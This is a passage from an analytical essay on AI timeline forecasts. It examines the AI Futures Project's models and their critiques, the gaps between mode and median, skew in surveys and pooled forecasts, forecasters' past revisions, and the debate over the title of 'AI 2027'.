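The test shows that the early peak came mostly from two judgements, the 45% and the 10%, neither of which was measured. It does not show that the forecast from 15 minutes was wrong, because nobody believed that AI had a nanosecond horizon. Lifland and Kokotajlo later estimated that someone who ruled out a superexponential trend, but accepted the rest of the model, would still give a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 more than a 10% chance. The updated models gave it roughly 25–40%.

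Johnson also suspected double counting. METR had found that time horizons doubled every 3.5 months from 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019 overall, and Lifland and Jurkovic cited this as evidence for a superexponential trend. But their model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the faster doubling too. Lifland answered that the two effects are distinct, since long tasks might become easier to master even if AI gave researchers no help. That is true, but the faster doubling cannot be full evidence for both effects, so the case for a superexponential trend has to rest mostly on the theoretical argument.

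### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a longer critique. He argued that the model had neither a strong conceptual justification nor validation against data, and that people should not base life decisions on such a model. Many different curves fit METR's measurements, and the model matched the past poorly when titotal ran it backwards.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team agreed that many curves fit the data and blamed the model's poor fit to the past mostly on a bug in how the code phased in AI's help with research. Fixing the bug made the median forecast nine months later and made the superexponential version fit the past much better. The team called the improved fit luck, because nobody had tested the fit before publication.

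Together, the corrections moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, which the team still considered a serious possibility. The drop changes the forecast's shape more than its size suggests, because most of the probability now lies after 2027.

The team moved further from its critics on the superexponential trend, deciding that 45% had been too low. It gave two reasons. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which a trend with steady doublings never reaches. Long tasks also draw on the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year project has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one, whereas one-minute and two-minute tasks have less in common.

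This directly affects the order of the mode and the median. If the accelerating runs bunch together, the median must fall within the bunch when they have more than half of the weight, but it can fall among the slower runs when they have less. The 45% weight was close to half, so a small change of opinion about the trend could move the median by years.

### Whether a time horizon can be infinite

One reader of the group's blog objected that an AI would be superhuman once it could manage tasks longer than a person could finish in a lifetime, so it does not need an infinite horizon. A software engineer may work for 40 years, which is about 18 doublings from 15 minutes on METR's scale. Steady doublings would cover that in under seven years.

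In its reply to titotal, the team attributes the disagreement to two meanings of "horizon". If the horizon measures a task's inherent difficulty, for instance by its number of steps, an infinite horizon makes no sense because some tasks will always be out of reach. The team instead measures tasks by how long people take, and on that scale an AI has an infinite horizon once it can do everything people can do, at the required speed and cost. This is coherent, but it depends on how METR scores success. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves pointed out that if the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people, the horizon will stay finite, though it might still become extremely long.

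Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that does not determine when the acceleration starts. The trend could stay steady until shortly before then, or jump when someone finds a new method. In December 2025 Kokotajlo estimated that, with everything else unchanged, the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in 2034 on a purely exponential trend, five years later than on the superexponential one. If horizons kept doubling every four months, as they had recently, AC would arrive in 2030 even on the exponential trend. A forecaster who is unsure about the trend should therefore spread some probability over the early 2030s, which makes the median later without removing the early peak.

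Another objection is that METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Lifland had already allowed for a gap of about 20 times by requiring 10 years on METR's tasks instead of six months on real ones, so a gap of 41 times adds only one doubling, or a few months. Naam's more serious evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If doublings on real work take longer, each remaining one adds to the delay, so the futures that need the most doublings are delayed the most. This is only four months of data from one company, but it is a reason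 to keep a longer tail.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced both earlier models and covers the path from coding to superintelligence in three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. The model extends METR's trend to estimate how much "effective compute" an automated coder (AC) requires. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows, given the company's chips, staff and help from AI.

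In the second stage, AI acquires research taste and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This goes faster if automated coding speeds up research a lot, or if AI's research taste is already good when coding is automated. In the third stage, AI does all the research and advances to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and beyond. This takes months in some runs, while in others progress stalls until the company has more compute.

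The new model's dates for the superhuman coder are much later. With Lifland's median parameters, it gives December 2031, compared with January 2027 or September 2028 for the old time-horizon model. The group breaks down the larger difference as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
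| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Limits on compute for experiments | about 1 year |

Slower growth in inputs, the usual argument for a late median, thus accounts for only about one of the five years, while weaker feedback accounts for about two. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast, because the model didn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before full automation, partly because of the bug. The group changed its views more because of better modelling than because of new evidence about AI.

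Lifland adjusted the result again, moving the median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 to account for possible mistakes in the model, though fewer than last time, and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland's final forecast had its 10th percentile in mid-2027 and its 90th percentile in 2085. This is more skewed than a lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median, which, counted from the end of 2025, would have its 90th percentile in about 2054.

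Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the forecast in both directions. The model's date conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that AC could not be more than five years away, given how far coding agents had come in the past year. But Kokotajlo also suspected that the recent burst of progress came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which could not continue at the same rate.

The third stage affects the shape of the TED-AI forecast. In the model's median case, better research taste alone does not produce an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of runs. In 17% of all runs, they speed up at least as strongly as in the model behind AI 2027, and this share rises to 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

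Early automation and a fast climb therefore tend to occur in the same runs. The speed-up shortens early runs more than late ones, which makes the peak for TED-AI earlier and sharper but leaves its tail long. Kokotajlo was unsure that this correlation was right, because companies that automate late will have far more compute. If the late runs also had a fast climb, the gap between mode and median would be smaller than in the model.

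### Median settings and the median of many runs

The group often explains its models with a single run in which every parameter is set to its median, because one run is easier to follow than thousands. The date from that run generally differs from the median date across the full set of simulations.

Suppose a milestone requires two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so the run with median settings takes four. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven. The total is at least seven years whenever either stage takes six, which happens in five of the nine combinations.

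If the stages always took equally long, the possible totals would be 2, 4 and 12 years, and the median would be 4 after all. The difference therefore depends on how closely the parameters are correlated. With only one uncertain parameter, there is no difference, provided that raising it always moves the date in the same direction.

The run with median settings can also give a later date than the median of the simulated runs. In the April 2025 time-horizon model, the trend was superexponential, steady or slowing. Lifland gave the superexponential trend, the fastest of the three, only a 45% probability, so his median setting was the steady trend. The run with median settings gave an arrival date of September 2028, but the median of the simulated runs was August 2027 because almost half of them followed the superexponential trend.

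A single run also can't show the most likely year, which depends on where many runs cluster. In the two-stage example, a run can total 4 years, but totals of 3, 7 and 8 years are each twice as likely.

### Coding uplift and the August forecasts

During 2026 the group changed some of the models' settings and then part of the method. By April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon required for AC from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months. These two changes, with data from newer models, moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

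In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. The group therefore added two other ways of estimating the distance, from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If it is u today and AC corresponds to U, the wait is

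d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)),

where d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for AC and a doubling time of 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028.

The result depends much less on the threshold for AC than the time-horizon method's result did. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays AC by less than four months. The doubling time matters more. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would give an earlier date of November 2027, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. All three methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo's forecast no longer depended on the disputed superexponential trend in time horizons.

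The forecasters still disagreed about the tail. These were their final forecasts for AC in August, on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

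The three forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, their medians are within 26 months, and their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. They shared a model and much of their evidence, so their medians differed mainly because they gave different weight to futures in which something goes slowly.

### Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate

In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic included an estimated 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. To check their simulations against this estimate, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the existing model that had reached that speed-up by November 2026. The median date for SAR among those runs was February 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

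The group set simpler extrapolations beside this result:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulated runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point of benchmark progress keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation of research tasks continues | late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of an explosion | some time in 2027 |
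| Staff reports of labour uplift continue | mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste differ only because one accounts for uncertainty in the parameters. Davidson's model assumes that a software intelligence explosion happens, so it isn't evidence that one will happen. Most of the other extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which makes them conservative, but the one based on staff reports may start from an exaggerated figure.

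Filtering changes the shape of the forecast as well as its date. Runs in which AI will not automate coding for decades almost never show a 1.7-fold speed-up already, so filtering removes them, and with them the forecast's long tail. The remaining runs are fast and close together, so the median moves back towards the peak, as it does in the invented forecast without its "later or never" row.

Very few runs passed the filter, because even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Such a surprising result might mean that progress is on one of the fastest paths the model allows, or that the model or the estimate is wrong. Filtering the runs assumes the first explanation.

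The group looked for errors in the model but called its analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The surviving runs usually match METR's figure because in them AI already has good research taste in September 2026, equal to a median researcher's in the typical run. Anyone who doubts that AI can already choose experiments that well also has reason to doubt the February date. The plain extrapolation of research taste, which usually starts from a lower level, gives a date about half a year later.

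The dates also became later when the group added a second filter, which required a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. Many of the runs that matched only the November figure had been accelerating more steeply, so the remaining runs were slower. With so few runs left, one extra data point can move the median noticeably.

The estimate may be off, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is real, and thinks METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, 32 reports would be correct and 96 mistaken, so a reported speed-up would have a 25% chance of being real. If SAR had a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 with a real speed-up and a 25% chance without one, the overall chance would be about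 41%. Because that is below 50%, the median would be later than 2027, though 2027 could still be the most likely year.

These invented figures are probably too pessimistic about the speed-up, because the 4% comes from the model alone and leaves out staff surveys and Anthropic's automation data, which already suggested that AI was helping a great deal. A smaller speed-up, such as 1.4, would also have been less surprising and would still make the forecast earlier. But the example shows that the gap for SAR closes only if the forecaster trusts both the estimate and the model.

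The filter is weaker evidence about TED-AI. The AI Futures Project calls the model's translation from research ability to general ability very rough. The model also builds in the link between SAR and TED-AI that Tadepalli questions, so selecting runs with fast research also selects runs with an early TED-AI.

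## What surveys and past revisions show

A few people chose the settings of the AI Futures Project's models, so the shape of those forecasts may reflect those people's habits. Forecasts from larger groups also have a longer tail of late dates than of early ones, although the methods for combining individual answers create part of this difference. Past forecasts offer a separate test because some of their dates have passed.

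### Quartiles from crowds and experts

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast the arrival of the first "general AI system", which must answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set and pass a Turing test. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the crowd gave such a system a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Around the middle of that year, Metaculus showed earlier dates.

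The table compares these with two readings from 2025. The February reading comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The October reading appeared alongside Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which is about an easier milestone. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and covers AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

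| Forecast | 25% | Median | 75% | Years from 25% to median | Years from median to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 4.7 | 12 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 (if before 2100) | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 11 | 15 |

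The upper gap is larger in every row, and more than twice as large on Metaculus. The Metaculus rows also fit the argument that late arrivals are harder to date than early ones. During 2025, the 25% point moved two years later and the 75% point moved seven years later. By mid-2026, the 25% point had moved back toward the present by about half a year, and the 75% point by almost nine years.

Part of the late tail in the Metaculus forecast may come from the requirement that a system assemble a Lego set. 80,000 Hours points out that robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could transform office work and research years before it met that requirement.

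None of these groups named a most likely year, but the quartiles sometimes show whether it falls before or after the median. If a forecast has a single peak, at the median or later, the probability per year rises until the median, so the second 25 percentage points of probability take no longer to accumulate than the first 25. On Metaculus in mid-2026, the first 25 points took about 21 months and the second 25 took 31. If that forecast has only one peak, the peak must therefore come before the median.

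This test does not settle the matter for the expert panel. Its first 25 points take about 13 years, the next 25 take 11 and the next 25 take 15, so the peak could be on either side of 2050. But these dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying by 0.8 leaves 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057. The peak stays where it was, so it probably comes before the median. (The calculation is rough, since it combines the median answers to two separate questions.)

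### How curve fitting and pooling affect the tail

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading conferences when machines will outperform humans. It asks about both "all tasks" and "all occupations". Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the overall forecast depends heavily on how the analyst combines them.

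| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% | Years from 20% to 50% | Years from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 16 | 63 |
| Occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 59 | 733 |
| Both, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 25 | 30 |

The upper gap is 12 times the lower one in the second row but only 1.2 times in the third. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that people gave to the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one cluster was near zero and another near 100%. The mean can't reach 80% until a date by which many people in the low cluster also think full automation is likely, so the 80% date of 2843 does not mean that a typical researcher was thinking about the 29th century.

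Averaging forecasts can produce a long tail even if no individual forecast has one. Suppose three forecasters each spread their probability evenly over ten years, the first over 2027 to 2036, the second over 2037 to 2046, and the third over 2080 to 2089. The average of their forecasts has its median at the end of 2041, 7.5 years after the lower quartile in mid-2034 and about 40 years before the upper quartile in mid-2082. If the analyst instead takes the middle of the three cumulative probabilities at each date, the result is the second person's forecast, which is symmetrical.

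Disagreement of this kind is common. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all their questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The long tail of a pooled forecast is therefore poor evidence that individual experts hold skewed forecasts. The pooled forecast may still be the best guide for someone who doesn't know which expert to believe, and for that person the long tail reflects real uncertainty.

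The individual answers are less skewed. For tasks, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, so the gap between 50% and 90% was twice the gap between 10% and 50%. For occupations, they were 40, 70 and 100 years, with no skew.

Earlier analysts could not have preserved that symmetry, because they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. A gamma distribution's mode always comes before its median, so the fitted curve would put the most likely year before the median whatever the respondent believed. It also has only two parameters and often misses one of the three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that more flexible curves barely changed the pooled dates, so the choice of curve matters little for the median, but it matters much more for the mode, which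 no respondent stated.

Wording has a large effect too. Researchers asked to name a date for tasks put the 50% point 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates put it 40 years away. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay on the survey's accuracy, reports that the median in the first survey, in 2016, was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. Anything able to do every task could presumably do every job, so most respondents had probably not thought the question through.

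Survey medians also move quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that between two surveys a year apart, the median for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. A difference of a few years between a median and an inferred mode therefore means very little.

### How two forecasters changed their minds

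Kokotajlo and Lifland have thought about the question far longer than most survey respondents. The AI Futures Project has published a history of their median forecasts for AGI, which it now equates with Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
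| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is inferred from the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. The April 2026 dates follow from a statement by Kokotajlo and colleagues that both medians for TED-AI had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The group's November 2026 forecasts imply that some members' medians for TED-AI are around 2027 or 2028, though part of that move may come from assuming no deliberate slowdown.

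The largest revisions were all towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by 43 years between 2018 and the end of 2022, and Lifland's by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark.

From 2022 to the start of 2026, though, Kokotajlo's median moved later about as fast as time passed. It was four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026. Most of the change came in 2025, when he thought events were running somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland's median moved later by four years between April and November 2025, after corrections to the group's first model, evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and early results from the new model.

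A forecaster's median moves later whenever time passes without transformative AI arriving, but this explains little of the shift to later medians in 2025. Suppose a forecaster had given a 5% chance of arrival in the nine months after April 2025. Once those months have passed without it, the new median is the date that used to be the 52.5% point. If the probability around the median is 10 percentage points a year, that date is three months later than the old median, whereas Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years.

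Other forecasters changed direction at the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about fifteen published forecasts. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, only Todd moved to an earlier date, while several others moved to later ones. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 then moved to an earlier date. These people read the same news and often each other's work, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifteen.

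A forecaster at the end of 2025 might have concluded from the recent slips that predicted AI dates tend to move later, and added a few years to compensate. Within months, that adjustment would have looked like a mistake. FutureSearch says that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they can, they should revise now. A history of slips is therefore a reason to move the whole forecast later if a persistent bias caused them, but not to keep the most likely year fixed and lengthen the tail.

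### Forecasts that have come due

AI 2027 made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade them. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at 75%. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them.

The individual results behind the average vary widely. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best system solved 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The speed-up of AI research also fell behind the prediction, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated how large it already was in early 2025.

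A pace below 100% should be expected from a right-skewed forecast, because the scenario depicted the authors' most likely year and they thought AI would probably arrive later. Such a pace therefore does not show that their medians were too early. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder at the time was 2030, about 63 months away, which implies a third of the scenario's pace. So far, progress has been slower than in the scenario but much faster than Lifland's median implied.

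This comparison assumes that progress continues at the same pace, but the argument about compute and staff is a reason to doubt that. If growth in those inputs doesn't slow until around 2028 or 2029, the grades for 2025 and 2026 can't be used to judge how long the tail should be.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. When Alexander graded the answers in 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late, including beating the best humans at folding laundry and at the video game Angry Birds. Of the 11 milestones with medians no later than 2023, five had arrived and six had not, which is close to the half expected from well-calibrated medians.

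The 2022 survey's record looks much worse, with nine of the same milestones arriving before their forecast dates and none arriving late. The comparison is unfair, though, because the survey's earliest median for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late by 2023. Any recent set of forecasts will seem to have put milestones too late, because early arrivals are counted immediately but a late one can't be recognised until its forecast date has passed.

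Even so, too many milestones arrived early for the grading date to explain. Eight of the nine arrived when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. With 32 milestones, one would expect at most about three such surprises, unless they tend to occur together. They probably do, since ChatGPT achieved five of the milestones within three months of the survey. Three others had already happened by 2021, so some of the error came from not knowing what the field had recently achieved, rather than from misjudging future progress.

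Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years away that sounds reasonable instead of estimating a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would not have moved if people had kept their original dates, and it would have moved six years later if they had always given the same number of years away. Answers chosen this way, and the quantiles computed from them, reflect how hard transformative AI sounds more than when it will arrive.

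Mathematics produced the most extreme errors. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that over 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and the median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

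Forecasts a year ahead have been better. In a survey for 2025, which 421 people answered, the median forecasts were close on several measures and wrong in both directions on others. These are the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
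| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accuracy on these predictions therefore gives little help in choosing between short and long forecasts. People can agree on what scores AI will reach but disagree about how much further it must go after that.

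Todd found that almost everyone's forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 had been too slow. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records on political questions) and the general public were furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

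These errors justify wide forecasts, as Ord also advises, but they don't determine which side should be wider. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate of the wait is four years. If past estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the plausible range is two to eight years, and the late side is twice as long as the early side. If they were typically wrong by two years either way, the range is two to six years, and the two sides are equal. Nobody has enough independent, completed forecasts of major AI milestones to tell which pattern fits better, and the answer may change if AI speeds up its own development.

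### Whether AI is like a late project

The evidence that people predict too early a finish is clearer for ordinary projects. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take, even when they know that similar plans have overrun. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked university students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

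Large projects have the same problem, with a longer tail. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 information-technology projects for a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The average cost overrun was 27%, but for one project in six, the overruns averaged 200% in cost and almost 70% in schedule. Flyvbjerg and other colleagues later found similarly extreme overruns in infrastructure such as dams, railways and nuclear power stations.

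Project overruns have a long tail partly for the same reason AI forecasts do. A two-year project can't finish more than two years early, but a lawsuit can delay it by five. One delay can also cause others, because a late component holds up everyone who needs it. If AI development worked this way, a date based on a plausible plan would be close to the most likely year, and the median would be later.

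The planning fallacy applies most directly to company leaders, who are forecasting their own work and have reasons to sound confident. The overrun Todd found, where "six months" meant six to 18 months, is typical. The fallacy applies less well to outsiders who extrapolate trends, because a trend fitted to actual release dates already includes any delays past the dates developers promised. Adding an allowance for overruns would count those delays twice.

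AI also has several developers, and the milestone arrives when the first of them succeeds, so one badly managed laboratory would hardly delay it. Suppose one company's wait follows the earlier lognormal example, with a median of 10 years and an 80% range of 3.6 to 28. If five such companies worked independently, the median wait for the first success would be about 4 years, with an 80% range of 2 to 7.7. The gap between the median and the top of the range would shrink from 18 years to under 4.

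AI companies are far from independent. They buy chips from the same factories, hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so a chip shortage or a missing idea would delay all of them. Competition removes the long delays that one company's mistakes would cause, but not those caused by shared obstacles, which probably matter more for the longest waits.

Overruns on projects such as railways are good evidence against treating a company's announced date as a median, but much weaker evidence about the shape of a forecast that already allows for slow growth, missing ideas and help from AI. Railway builders have a fixed route and know how to lay track, while nobody has a complete design for transformative AI. The missing work may include an invention nobody has thought of, which can make the tail of late dates longer than a railway's. There may also be a shortcut, as when a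 method developed for one kind of task turns out to work for many. Unlike a half-built railway, a partly finished AI researcher may also help to complete itself.

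## Which date a scenario should show and a planner should use

Someone whose forecast has a long tail still has to choose one date when writing a scenario or setting a deadline. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put their most likely year in the title of *AI 2027*, and readers have argued about it since.

### The title of "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2024, when work on the first draft began. AI Futures Project says he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him. The scenario came out two months later, still set in 2027. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

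The group originally disclosed in AI 2027's first footnote that the authors' medians were somewhat later and that the scenario showed "something like our mode", but many people missed it. One sympathetic commentary, *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, reported that events since publication had moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028, and he had to explain that it had moved before publication. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page to say that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were later.

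Some readers thought a footnote was not enough. When Ord published *Broad Timelines*, one of them wrote that choosing the most likely year felt a bit disingenuous. Given medians of 2028 and 2031, this reader would have expected a story set in 2029 or 2030, and feared that many people would dismiss the authors once 2027 passed.

Lifland replied that a mode is a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. He said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. But he accepted that a date between his own and Kokotajlo's would probably have been reasonable too.

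2027 only just met Lifland's rule on his own numbers, as FutureSearch quotes him giving 15–20% to AGI by 2027. That year would have failed the rule for FutureSearch's own forecasters, who put their 10th percentile for a superhuman coder in 2027. The rule is very permissive, since it would also have allowed 2031 and probably 2040. It excludes extreme dates but gives no reason to prefer the mode to the median.

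Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, objected to the title, which he thought gave up credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo answered that the group would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained before publication. Kokotajlo had first wanted "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been the only better option.

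Another commenter doubted that the year mattered much, arguing that nobody will hold the title against the authors if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would have looked nearly as bad if it isn't. That is plausible for a difference of two years, but some critics are waiting for this particular date. One of them, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, imagined gloating at Christmas 2027. Ord suspects that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining.

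The first complaints came in January 2026, when newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, compared the new date for autonomous coding, in the early 2030s, with the old date of 2027. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described 2027 as a central estimate, but it was not the central estimate of any of the scenario's authors at publication.

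AI Futures Project objected to several of these stories. Some implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Others mistook the date on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site defaulted to Lifland's settings. The group conceded that comparing modes with medians was an easy mistake, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

For Kokotajlo's AGI forecast, the size of the delay depends on which dates one compares:

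| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |

Kokotajlo had come to expect slower progress by any of these measures, so the newspapers were right about the direction of the change. But three months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their dates earlier again. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had shown for April 2027.

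Transformative AI arriving in 2027 would not settle the dispute over the title. Readers in 2025 needed to know how likely that year seemed at the time, and a one-in-five estimate can be reasonable even if the event happens.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The year in its title is therefore a proposed date, not a forecast. Anyone who read both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* as forecasts would conclude that the group now expected superintelligence 13 years later than before, even though its medians moved earlier that year.

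### The most likely year and the most likely story

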